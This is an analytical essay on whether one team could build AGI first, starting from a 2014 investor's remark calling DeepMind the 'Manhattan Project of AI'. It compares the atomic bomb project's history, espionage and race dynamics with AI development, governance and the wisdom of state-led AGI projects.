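# Could one team build artificial general intelligence first, and what would a "Manhattan Project of AI" mean for safety and governance?

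## Where did the claim that one team would build AGI come from, and what does it say?

On 26 January 2014 Google confirmed that it was buying DeepMind, a London company little known outside its field. Its founders had set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do about the full range of human intellectual work at human level or better. *Google to Buy Artificial Intelligence Startup DeepMind for $400M* (Gannes, 2014) broke the news on the technology site Re/code and described a secretive firm whose website was only a landing page. The story at first wrongly listed Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, as a founder. Re/code's corrected version, which survives in *Artificial intelligence company acquired by Google* (2014), named the founders as Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Tallinn as an investor and adviser. One source told the site that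 DeepMind had at least 50 people and more than $50 million in funding. *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind* (Oreskovic and Roumeliotis, 2014) reported the next day that Google would not discuss the price.

Re/code's coverage of the sale reportedly also included a remark from an unnamed early investor in DeepMind. The investor said that if anyone built AGI, it would be this team, and that people should think of the company as the Manhattan Project of AI, after the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Neither Gannes's first report nor the updated copy includes the remark, so its gist is more reliable than any exact wording.

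The speaker had money in the company. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, a feature for The Economist's magazine 1843, puts the sale price at $600 million and the early investors' return at 5,000%, or about fifty times what they put in. Google had already agreed to buy, so praise could no longer raise the price much, but an investor who has just sold a company still has reasons to want it to look historic. Hassabis had also sought backers who already believed in AGI, so they were not neutral judges. According to Hodson, he spent a year trying to get an invitation to the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expect machine intelligence to transform the world, mainly for the chance of a minute with Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who funded the conference. Thiel then supplied £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million.

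But the early investors had seen the inside of a company that almost nobody else had seen, so they were well placed to judge its staff. Outsiders also rated the staff highly. Re/code's sources in the AI community called DeepMind a formidable player and an aggressive recruiter. Even so, one of the early investors, Thiel, had stopped putting in money by late 2012 because he found the company too expensive and too mainstream, according to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk.

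### What counts as getting there

Definitions of AGI vary, and there is no agreed test for it. Hodson defines it as a hypothetical program that performs intellectual tasks as well as a human or better. A TIME profile of Legg describes it as able to do "practically any cognitive task a human can do". When Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI was on the horizon, Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) described it as AI that can match or outdo humans. These definitions set slightly different thresholds, which matters when deciding who reached AGI first. One company's system might do most office work before it can do original science, while a rival's might do original science but still fail at office work. Both companies could then claim in good faith to have built AGI first.

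Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Many people think AGI matters because they expect superintelligence to follow soon after it. The usual reasoning, as Hodson gives it, is that skull size and the body's energy supply limit a human brain, whereas a program is limited by the number of available processors and, if it can do intellectual work, can work on improving itself. Hodson is not persuaded and says this future rests on "a scaffolding of untested presumptions".

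A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the best capability of the day. Its position depends on its people and its compute, the processing power used to train and run models, measured in operations or numbers of chips. It uses both to produce model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In 2014, DeepMind had a strong team but not enough compute. According to the *Book review*, Facebook offered more money than Google did, but Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough processing power. A developer cannot easily keep any of these assets to itself, because researchers can leave for a competitor, anyone with enough money can buy chips, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

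### Three claims in one

The investor's remark, without the comparison to the bomb, is that if anyone builds AGI, one identifiable team will build it first. This is the single-team claim. The investor could have believed it while thinking that AGI was a century away or impossible. Many people in 2014 did think AGI was remote. A discussion on LessWrong that month, *Google may be trying to take over the world*, quotes a machine learning researcher who told Re/code that the field was "a hell of a long way" from needing to worry about AI ethics.

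Some invented numbers make the structure easier to see. Write A for "someone builds AGI by 2050" and D for "DeepMind builds it first, by 2050". The investor was offering an opinion about P(D | A), the probability of D given A. The unconditional probability is

P(D) = P(A) × P(D | A).

If P(A) is 10% and P(D | A) is 60%, then P(D) is 6%. Someone with those beliefs would agree that DeepMind was the team and would also bet heavily against DeepMind ever building AGI.

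"It would be this team" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the team is more likely than any other to build AGI first, or that it will be the one to do so. Suppose that, if AGI is built, DeepMind has a 30% chance of being first and each of ten rivals has a 7% chance. An honest investor asked to pick one team would pick DeepMind, because it is more than four times as likely to be first as any single rival, but there is still a 70% chance that another team gets there first. People who praise a company in conversation rarely make this distinction.

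The conditional also depends on when AGI arrives. A team that leads in 2014 has a good chance of winning a race that ends in 2018 and a poorer chance in one that ends in 2040, since a long race leaves time for new companies, new methods and defections. Suppose DeepMind's chance of being first is 80% if AGI comes within five years and 20% if it comes later. Someone who thinks that AGI, if it comes, has a one in ten chance of coming that early should put DeepMind's overall chance at 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%. So doubt about whether AGI was near should have lowered confidence in the "then" as well as the "if".

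People usually hear two further claims in the remark, though neither follows from the claim that a single team will build AGI. The first is that the winner will be well ahead of everyone else. The second is that being first matters, because the winner gains lasting power or gets to decide how carefully the technology is introduced. The Manhattan Project makes both easy to assume, since the United States had atomic bombs four years before any other country and ended a war with them.

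The investor's remark, "if anyone, then them," is equally consistent with very different chances that DeepMind wins clearly and that the win matters. For example, DeepMind could be first in 60 of 100 imagined futures in which someone builds AGI. If a rival catches up within six months in 48 of those 60, DeepMind is the clear winner in 12. If the lead then comes to little in 9 of those 12, because governments step in or the system is useful but not dominant, DeepMind wins clearly and the win matters in only 3 of the 100 futures. But if rivals catch up in only 6 of the 60, and the lead comes to little in only 4 of the remaining 54, that number rises to 50.

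It helps to separate these claims because different evidence bears on each. Talent, money and compute are evidence about who will be first. Whether there will be a clear winner depends on how fast competitors can reproduce a result once they know it is possible. Whether being first matters depends on what an AGI could do for its owner in the months before others had one, which nobody could measure in 2014.

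### One careful team

DeepMind's founders thought in similar terms. In a February 2016 lecture recorded by the University of Oxford (2016), Hassabis called the company "a sort of Apollo program" for AI. In a newspaper interview, he also compared it to the Manhattan Project in the scale of its ambition and the quality of its recruits. He said that DeepMind could hire the best scientists from each country each year, and had more ideas than people to work on them.

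This use of the phrase is loose, and the investor's probably was too. In the stricter sense, a Manhattan Project of AI is a state-led project that pools a country's leading AI researchers and computing power to build AGI first, usually in secret. DeepMind did not fit that definition, because it was a private company owned by Google and published much of its research.

Mallaby, however, attributes to Hassabis an idea closer to the original. In passages that the *Book review* quotes, Hassabis shared the assumption that a "singleton" scenario gave the best chance of safe AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making body at the top, but Mallaby's use seems narrower, closer to one developer with no serious competitor. In the same passages, Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in "a secluded research center" to finish the work on superintelligence.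 Mallaby likens this to the Manhattan Project's secret site in New Mexico and to the space station in *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted boy who trains to save humanity and with whom Hassabis identified. By this account, the research centre came up in conversation from time to time, so it was more a recurring idea than a plan with a site and a budget.

The safety argument behind the claim is that a team that fears a rival has a reason to skip tests, while a team without rivals can stop when something looks wrong. But this argument needs much more than the investor's conditional. DeepMind had to be first, it had to be far enough ahead to pause without being overtaken, and what it did with the time had to affect the outcome. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (Knowles, 2026), a review of Mallaby's book for The Spectator, describes the book's narrative as centred on Hassabis's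 hope of making DeepMind the first company to create AGI. A person with that hope would like to conclude that the world is safest if his own company has no competition. This doesn't refute the argument, but it is a reason to have someone with less at stake check it.

Shortly before DeepMind's founding, Legg had proposed a slightly different plan in an online comment. A single parent organisation would back several competing teams, drop those that stalled, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once one team made serious progress, the organisation would turn to making the design as safe as possible. Legg also worried early on about what would happen without such an organisation. *Google DeepMind society too must ask more ethical questions* (2014), a post on a Harvard blog, quotes his 2011 warning that by the time mainstream researchers took the risks seriously, companies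 or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

Selling to Google put the careful team inside a company with shareholders. The founders tried to deal with this by contract. Hodson reports that, before the sale closed, they signed an agreement that would give an ethics board control of any AGI. This was one of several attempts at independent oversight that achieved little.

### The second Manhattan Project

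On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", suggested that many of the field's top fifty or so people might join, and proposed a nonprofit structure so that the technology would belong to the world. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. That December the two men and several researchers announced OpenAI.

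Altman evidently accepted much of what the investor had said. He treated Google, which by then mainly meant DeepMind, as the likely winner and assumed that being first mattered, but he did not accept that the outcome was settled. Awkwardly, the single-team claim gives anyone who believes it and dislikes the team in question a motive to found another, and the more convincing the claim is, the stronger the motive. In this case, fear of a single team led to a second one, which was also compared to the Manhattan Project.

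Fear was not the only motive. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 but lost to Google, and Mallaby portrays him as still bitter a year later. Mallaby also describes a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at Musk's rocket company SpaceX, to which Hassabis invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman in good faith. Both later backed OpenAI, and in Mallaby's account Hassabis felt that they had used DeepMind's own plans to double-cross him. If the meeting took place in August 2015, the usual date, Altman had made his proposal three months earlier, so OpenAI cannot have started with any betrayal at that meeting.

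Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable, even without Altman and Musk. The LessWrong reviewer is unconvinced, and points out that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now have agreed on nuclear treaties. Mallaby has the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether DeepMind could have remained the only team. In January 2014, Re/code's sources already described DeepMind as competing for talent with Google, Facebook and Baidu. After Google bought DeepMind, it kept a separate AI laboratory, Google Brain, and merged the two only in 2023. Altman and Musk may have changed the pace of the race and how much the leading teams trusted one another.

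A few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". He has since said publicly that he would have liked the last steps towards AGI to happen in something like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many European governments fund together. Such a laboratory would still bring the scientists together in one place, but it would no longer belong to DeepMind.

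## What was the Manhattan Project, and how far does the comparison with AI hold?

The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme in which the United States Army, with British help, built the first atomic bombs. Much of the early theory came from Britain, and far more of the money went on factories than on Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico where physicists designed the weapons. Los Alamos accounted for only about 4% of the cost, but it is usually what people have in mind when they compare an AI company to the project.

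### How the project grew

In December 1938 Otto Hahn, a German chemist, discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Within months physicists in several countries realised that each split might release enough neutrons to split more atoms, in a chain reaction that could power a bomb. A letter from Albert Einstein and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, dated August 1939, reached President Roosevelt that October, but the committee that followed had little money and was poorly managed. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts American spending at about $15 million in the three years before the army took over and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after.

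British work did much to bring about the change. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a pound or two of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. A French estimate from the year before was tens of tons. The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, which reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. According to Ord, Lyman Briggs, who headed the American committee, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Ord writes that they heard about it only when Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, however, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American war research, had received a draft from their London office that July. Both accounts can be true, since Bush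 and Conant had their own channel to London.

General Leslie Groves took command in September 1942, and the project got top priority for scarce materials. The army named its engineer districts after places, and this one was called "Manhattan" because its first headquarters was on Broadway. Wellerstein (2013) found in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Turnover was high, and at one site about a fifth of the construction workforce quit or lost their jobs each month. Wellerstein therefore estimates that around half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945.

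Ord puts the cost up to that month at $1.83 billion, with a peak in 1944 of about 0.4% of American GDP. The total was large for one weapon but equalled only nine days of the country's war spending. The B-29 bomber, which carried the bombs to Japan, cost more, at about $3 billion, according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*.

About 60% of the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where workers separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and because it is chemically identical to the rest, separating it takes enormous plants. Another 20% went to Hanford in Washington State, where reactors turned ordinary uranium into plutonium. This new element also works in a bomb, and chemists can separate it much more easily. Hanford's construction camp housed 50,000 people at its peak, according to the Department of Energy. All scientific work,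 including Los Alamos, accounted for 8% of the money.

An atomic bomb could be made from uranium or plutonium, and Groves paid to pursue both. Uranium was hard to obtain but easy to detonate, since a gun barrel could fire one piece into another. Plutonium was easier to obtain, but an impurity made it react too early in a gun, so Los Alamos had to learn to crush a ball of it inwards with precisely shaped explosives, a method called implosion. The project also tried several methods of enriching uranium at the same time, and engineers realised only late in the war that the methods worked best in series, each handling the stage of enrichment that suited it. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August.

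### Was it one team?

The Manhattan Project had one commander, one budget and one goal. Under that command, universities, industrial contractors and laboratories did the work, and some of them pursued competing solutions to the same problem. This structure is closer to the parent organisation with several teams that Legg proposed before DeepMind existed than to the single brilliant company in the investor's remark.

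The Manhattan Project also absorbed a British programme. British scientists were ahead on theory in 1941, and told the Americans that a bomb had to use fast neutrons, a point the American programme had missed for two years. But Britain was at war, and Brown writes in *U.S.-UK Nuclear Cooperation After 50 Years* that a year after the MAUD report it lacked the steel and skilled men to build even a pilot separation plant. John Anderson, the minister in charge, called the British research "a dwindling asset", and he was right, because the Americans soon saw less reason to let British scientists in. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 pooled the two countries' work and barred either from passing information to others or using the bomb without the other's consent. The British Mission at Los Alamos had only 19 people, and the Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the British role under the agreement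 as secondary.

The United States built the atomic bomb first because it had the money and the factories, and it absorbed the British team on its own terms. Yet in the summer of 1941 Britain had the better theory and was the likely winner, judging by the quality of ideas. DeepMind's sale to Google, made to get access to processors, followed a somewhat similar pattern. In both cases early skill mattered less than the means to use it at scale, which is a reason for less confidence in any forecast based mainly on how good a team is.

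The project also had no close rivals partly because of its own head start. According to *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb*, an essay on LessWrong, the bomb would have come several years later without the project, and probably to several countries at about the same time. If so, the United States had a monopoly because its government decided to spend heavily before any other did.

### The race with Germany

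Fear of a German bomb drove the project's founders, many of whom had fled the Nazis. The fear was reasonable in 1939, since Germans had discovered fission and their war office had a secret nuclear project by that spring. But the German programme never grew beyond research. Its scientists wrongly measured how well graphite slows neutrons and never found the mistake, so they depended on heavy water, which was scarce. Its main source was a plant in occupied Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The German scientists tried the efficient arrangement of uranium inside a reactor only in February 1945, weeks before Allied troops overran them.

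The Germans had also stopped trying to win the race. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, they had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, notes that American fear peaked in mid-1942, just as the German effort lost its priority. That June, Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany and assumed that the other side was as clever as his own and would make the same choice. German scientists knew of the same possibilities but judged the work too hard and too risky.

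The Allies learned only gradually that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. British intelligence, which had a spy in German scientific publishing, concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no real progress. In January 1944 Groves replied that he could not accept this as final while there were still definite possibilities that it was wrong. That June the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, spoke of the race in the past tense to members of Congress. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the troops into Europe to inspect laboratories and question scientists, concluded in November 1944 that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. He still wanted confirmation, which came in the spring of 1945.

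The army's Manhattan District had spent about $360 million by the end of 1943, roughly a fifth of what it would spend by August 1945, according to monthly figures from the official history that appear in the comments under Wellerstein's 2013 article. So it spent about four fifths of the money after British intelligence had concluded that there was no serious competitor.

The project went on for several reasons. Nobody could prove that Germany had no bomb, and being wrong would have been so disastrous that even a small doubt seemed to justify almost anything. Wellerstein adds that this was convenient for Groves. The United States was also still fighting Japan, which had no bomb, and the aim gradually shifted from deterring Germany to attacking Japan. The money already spent was another reason. Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, told him Congress would want to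 know what it had got for two billion dollars. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British Mission, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once it was clear that there was no race with Germany.

### Soviet spies and the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union, a wartime ally, did catch up, helped by spies. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, so Soviet officials had it at about the same time as the American scientists, perhaps slightly earlier. Spies later told them that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British Mission, and other spies in the laboratory passed on very detailed information about the implosion bomb. Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet programme, noted in 1944 that his latest batch of documents came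 to about 3,000 pages.

Some of the secrets leaked without spies. In 1940 Soviet physicists noticed that prominent names had vanished from the scientific journals and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb. A few days after Nagasaki, Groves released a public report meant to set the limits of what scientists could discuss. Its first edition contained a sentence about a reactor problem that he wanted to keep secret, and the second edition left it out. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence and inferred from the deletion that the problem mattered. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most valuable fact, that a bomb was possible. Until then, a government that tried to build one risked spending a fortune and getting nothing for it.

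The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945. Ord reports that spying is often thought to have saved the Soviet programme one to two years. On that estimate, the American lead would have been five or six years without espionage, which cut it by a fifth to a third. Most of the lead survived because stolen designs did not supply the fissile material. The Soviet Union was short of ore, needed its own reactors, and by some estimates put about 600,000 people to work, more than the Americans had. The American lead in fusion bombs was shorter. The United States tested one in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a device that used some fusion in 1953, though its first "true" fusion bomb came in 1955.

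### How the bomb compares with AI

The Manhattan Project's scientists knew what they were trying to build, and everyone present at the Trinity test could see that the bomb had exploded. AI developers have no such test for AGI, so a state project could reach its goal without knowing it. The project would also be hard to schedule, because nobody can say what would complete it.

The bomb's designers could predict from theory roughly what the finished weapon would do. The MAUD committee predicted, four years in advance, that 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, more than twice what its design needed, and exploded with the force of about 13,000 tons. This was a good forecast for a weapon nobody had built. The committee's cost forecast was far worse, as the American uranium plants cost more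 than 40 times its estimate. AI developers are in nearly the reverse position. They can work out the cost of a training run from the number of chips and the time it takes, but they have to train and test the model to find out what it can do.

This contrast can be overstated, because the Manhattan Project also involved a lot of trial and error. Nobody knew which enrichment method would work, the plutonium gun failed, and American engineers abandoned the centrifuge, which small teams developed after the war into the most efficient enrichment method. But physicists understood how the thing they were trying to make would behave, even when they didn't know how to make it, whereas even finished AI systems are poorly understood.

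Adam Tooze, an economic historian, thinks the most important difference between the Manhattan Project and AI is where the money comes from. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026), the Arabic edition of his Financial Times column, he describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state industrial policy. AI, by contrast, grew out of the search engine and advertising business. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the costs grew. This difference matters most to anyone who wants to be able to stop AI development. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) passes on a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash, but stopping the AI boom might well cause one.

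The Manhattan Project differs from AI development more in who owned the result than in who did the work. Nearly everyone in the project's peak workforce was on a contractor's payroll, so private firms built the bomb too. But they built it for the government, which owned it, and they could not sell it to anyone else. Groves had his own reasons to keep attention on the German threat, but they were not commercial. The head of an AI company who calls for caution has shares, investors and competitors to think about. Tooze notes that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk, people immediately suspected them of seeking regulation that would protect their position.

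Private companies also need customers, and this changes how the technology spreads. The bomb had one use, whereas Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, expect AGI to be valuable in countless fields, like other general-purpose technologies. They conclude that a country will gain more from applying AI widely than from having it first. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out a danger of this wide use. An AI company releases its product to the public, which never happened with the atomic bomb, and the harm comes later, when some users misuse it.

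The comparison holds better for scarce materials. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore, and advocates of controlling AI now hope to control the supply of advanced chips in a similar way. But Ord points out that low-grade ore is so abundant that the Allies could never have kept control for long, although the shortage did slow the Soviet programme. Chessen and Martell expect China to make up for its lack of the best chips by using older ones in larger numbers and more efficiently.

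A shortage of chips also limits a country less than a shortage of uranium or plutonium. Every new bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, so a country that cannot get any cannot build a bomb, however good its designs. Chips are needed to train and run a model, but anyone who has the model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. A country short of chips can still run someone else's model, though perhaps fewer copies of it.

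This makes secrecy both more important and harder to keep. When Fuchs gave away the design of the implosion bomb, Soviet engineers still had to produce plutonium, whereas a spy who copies a model's weights takes the finished product. A rival may not even need a spy. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can harvest what they need from the publicly released models on which American military systems rely. They can do this through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to transfer much of the other's ability cheaply. Distillation has no close equivalent in the history of the bomb.

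Ord argues that leaks would probably leave a leading AI team almost no time for safety work it had put off. Some people have suggested that such a team could make AI more powerful first and work on controlling it just before AGI. But Ord expects that even with security as good as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would probably leak within two months to two years, and rivals would then be close behind. His range is a rough guide because it comes from a single conflict in which one power spied very effectively and the others hardly tried. But a company that sells access to its models, and whose staff can leave for a competitor, has less protection than Los Alamos had.

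The last difference is what happens when the project succeeds. A working atomic bomb stayed in storage until somebody ordered its use. The only runaway disaster its builders worried about was that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a possibility they checked. AGI may be dangerous as soon as it works. If its developers have not solved alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what they or society intend, a more capable system is more dangerous, including to its owner. Tooze observes that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisations, and that weapons able to threaten everyone came only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. The world therefore had some years to get used to the smaller weapon. Whether it will have similar time to adjust to AGI depends on how quickly superintelligence follows, if it follows at all.

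### Is AGI one large project away?

Some of these differences could shrink as AI matures. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, accept that AI research was then much less mature than nuclear physics on the eve of the Manhattan Project, but ask how anyone could tell when that had changed. They describe a field as on the "runway" when its main theoretical problems are solved and a massively funded engineering effort could reach its goal in a few years.

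Their argument depends on a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. If the American government had spent 40% of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. Ten years later the problem had separate parts, such as enrichment, metallurgy and explosive lenses, and money could speed up each of them.

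They consider three possibilities. AI might be approaching a runway, it might already be on one without anyone having noticed, or there might never be one, because a single cheap discovery would turn existing systems into AGI. In 2020 they thought the first most likely. They propose six signals for telling these apart:

- researchers have a list of sub-problems that together would amount to AGI;
- they know how performance grows with compute, data and other things that money can buy;
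- progress depends more on capital than on rare talent;
- there are several approaches to the likely bottlenecks, which teams can try in parallel;
- experiments give quick results;
- well-informed companies and governments behave as if the runway had arrived.

The 2020 verdict relied heavily on the last of these. No AI laboratory had multibillion-dollar annual funding at the time, although five technology companies had research budgets of more than $10 billion a year. Levin and Maas reasoned that those companies would have been spending far more on AGI if anyone could have made a convincing case that it was within reach.

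Spending on AI is now approaching the scale of the Manhattan Project. In April 2025, Chessen and Martell wrote that training a single model could cost $100 billion by 2027, which is also their figure for a year of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Tooze describes companies whose spending has outgrown their own cash and who have turned to junk bonds. Governments have also changed how they talk about AI. Gibbons cites an official commission that advised Congress in 2024 to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme, and an energy secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" the following year.

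AI also scores well on the signals that concern capital, knowledge of what money buys, and speed. Developers have "scaling laws", formulas that relate a model's training error to its size, data and compute. They can test changes on small models before paying for large ones, and can test a finished model as often as they like, whereas Groves's scientists ran only one full test before the United States bombed Hiroshima. Talent is still scarce, but developers can spend money to get more research done to the extent that AI systems can do the research themselves.

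The evidence is mixed on whether AI development has parallel approaches like the Manhattan Project's. Groves's two routes to a bomb had almost nothing in common beyond the raw uranium, so no single obstacle could have stopped both. Several companies are working on artificial general intelligence, but Chessen and Martell complain that private investment is heavily biased towards one family of designs. Companies that use similar methods might all run into the same obstacle.

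AI developers have no complete list of sub-problems to solve. They can name things that their models do badly, but without an agreed account of AGI they cannot show that fixing those things would produce it. Scaling laws do not fill the gap, because they predict error on a training task, not which abilities will appear. Large sums reliably buy better systems, but nobody can say how long it would take to reach AGI. Groves, by contrast, could schedule both routes to the bomb to finish before the war ended.

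Levin and Maas give a reason not to rely too heavily on the behaviour of companies and governments as a sign of how near AGI is. In the 1980s the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year for a decade on something close to AGI because it misjudged how near that goal was. Investors can make the same mistake with larger sums.

Levin and Maas define a sprint as a project with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing ones. They estimated that this would take about $80 billion a year and thought it would be beyond private companies, but companies can now spend that much. If a leading company's project already cost $100 billion a year, one ten times larger would cost $1 trillion. On Chessen and Martell's figures, that is about 4% of American GDP, ten times the Manhattan Project's peak share. A government could still contribute secrecy, land, electricity and the power to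 merge companies. But it could not raise spending more than a hundredfold, as an official decision did in 1942, because private investors have already provided much of that increase.

Levin and Maas worried most about what governments would do once they believed there was a runway to AGI. Each government might reason that if it can sprint to AGI, its rivals can too, and so start at once without being sure. Compton reasoned this way about Germany in June 1942, but he was wrong about the German program.

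### Should people keep using the comparison?

Chessen and Martell would replace the Manhattan Project with the Apollo programme as a model for AI. Apollo cost about the same share of GDP, but it was public and civilian, and it spread useful technology and training through American society. They think a secret, military AI project would concentrate power and lose the public's trust. They cite nuclear power as a warning, because by their count it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet its association with the bomb did it lasting damage. They also fear that a secret project would start a race that China, which builds power stations much faster, might win.

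Their argument about trust is persuasive, but Apollo shares some of the Manhattan Project's defects as a model for AI. Both projects had a goal that anyone could recognise, and both were races against a rival power. Their programme would not be fully open either, since they want the most expensive models protected from theft as national assets. Much of what they propose, such as help for small businesses that want to adopt AI, has more to do with adapting to AGI than with building it.

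Gibbons objects that nuclear analogies of every kind are misdirecting AI policy, though she accepts one parallel. She compares the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, to the heads of AI companies who decide alone whether to release a powerful model. Both cases show the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Tooze complains that people who invoke the Manhattan Project talk about it more than about Hiroshima. He suspects that they find the project reassuring because they know how the story ends, with the war won and humanity still here.

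People who use the comparison draw different lessons from it, and not all of them find it reassuring. *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, published by the left-wing news site Common Dreams, calls the project a warning and not a blueprint. *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025), published by The National Interest, argues that the real lessons were talent and steady research funding, and that China is the country applying them. Ord's history gives some support to the point about talent, since scientists were harder to find than money, and Hitler had driven many of the best to America. Citing the project settles very little, because it can support a case for either disarmament or competing harder.

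The best defence of the comparison is that nuclear history can be useful even where the two cases differ. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She accepted most of the usual objections, including that AI is digital, hard to detect and largely in private hands, but found that researchers often use the history in ways that these differences do not undermine. They draw on it for concepts to describe rivalry, for examples of policies that failed, and as a reminder that governments once seriously discussed ideas as radical as handing the bomb to an international body. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. Ord makes a similar case when he calls the bomb's history an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land". Five powers tried to build the bomb at the same time,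 which is as close to an experiment as history usually offers.

The comparison also helps us understand the people involved. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, studied Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb to learn why scientists built something they knew to be terrible, and found reasons that AI developers give today. Frisch and Peierls wrote in 1940 that the bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They added that Germany might be developing one, and that the most effective reply would be a similar weapon. Tallarita concludes that people will very probably build superintelligence, if it is possible, for some of the same reasons.

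The Allies could have checked whether Germany was likely to build the bomb first. But Groves did not appoint a group to investigate the German programme until late 1943, about a year after German officials had decided against a serious attempt. A government considering a race to AGI because a rival might be racing could start by investigating whether the rival is trying to build it.

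## Has one team pulled ahead since 2014?

For about three years after Google bought it, DeepMind looked like the team the investor had described, with results unlike those of any other laboratory. In 2015 it published a program that had learned to play dozens of Atari video games from only the pixels and the score. In March 2016 its AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one, about a decade earlier than many experts had expected. AlphaZero followed in 2017 and learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without studying human games.

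The idea that ended this lead came from another part of Google. In June 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google Brain and Google Research, published *Attention Is All You Need*, which described a neural network design called the transformer. Earlier language networks processed text one word at a time, so they made poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. A transformer learns how the words in a passage relate to each other by processing them all together, so it trains much faster on the same hardware. Google published the design for anyone to use.

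From 2018, OpenAI trained transformers to predict the next word of a text, and kept making them bigger. GPT-3, released in 2020, had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, released a year earlier. Also in 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws for language models, which gave investors some reason to think that larger models would be better. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. If any team has had a clear lead since 2014, it was OpenAI at that point, and Google and Anthropic took roughly a year to match GPT-4.

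Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Two of his co-founders were first authors on the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers. Google responded to ChatGPT by merging Google Brain with DeepMind in April 2023 and putting Hassabis in charge. This makes the investor's prediction hard to score. If Google DeepMind builds AGI first, the investor could fairly claim to have been about half right, because much of the merged laboratory's staff never belonged to the company that Google bought, and Suleyman, one of DeepMind's three founders, joined Microsoft in 2024.

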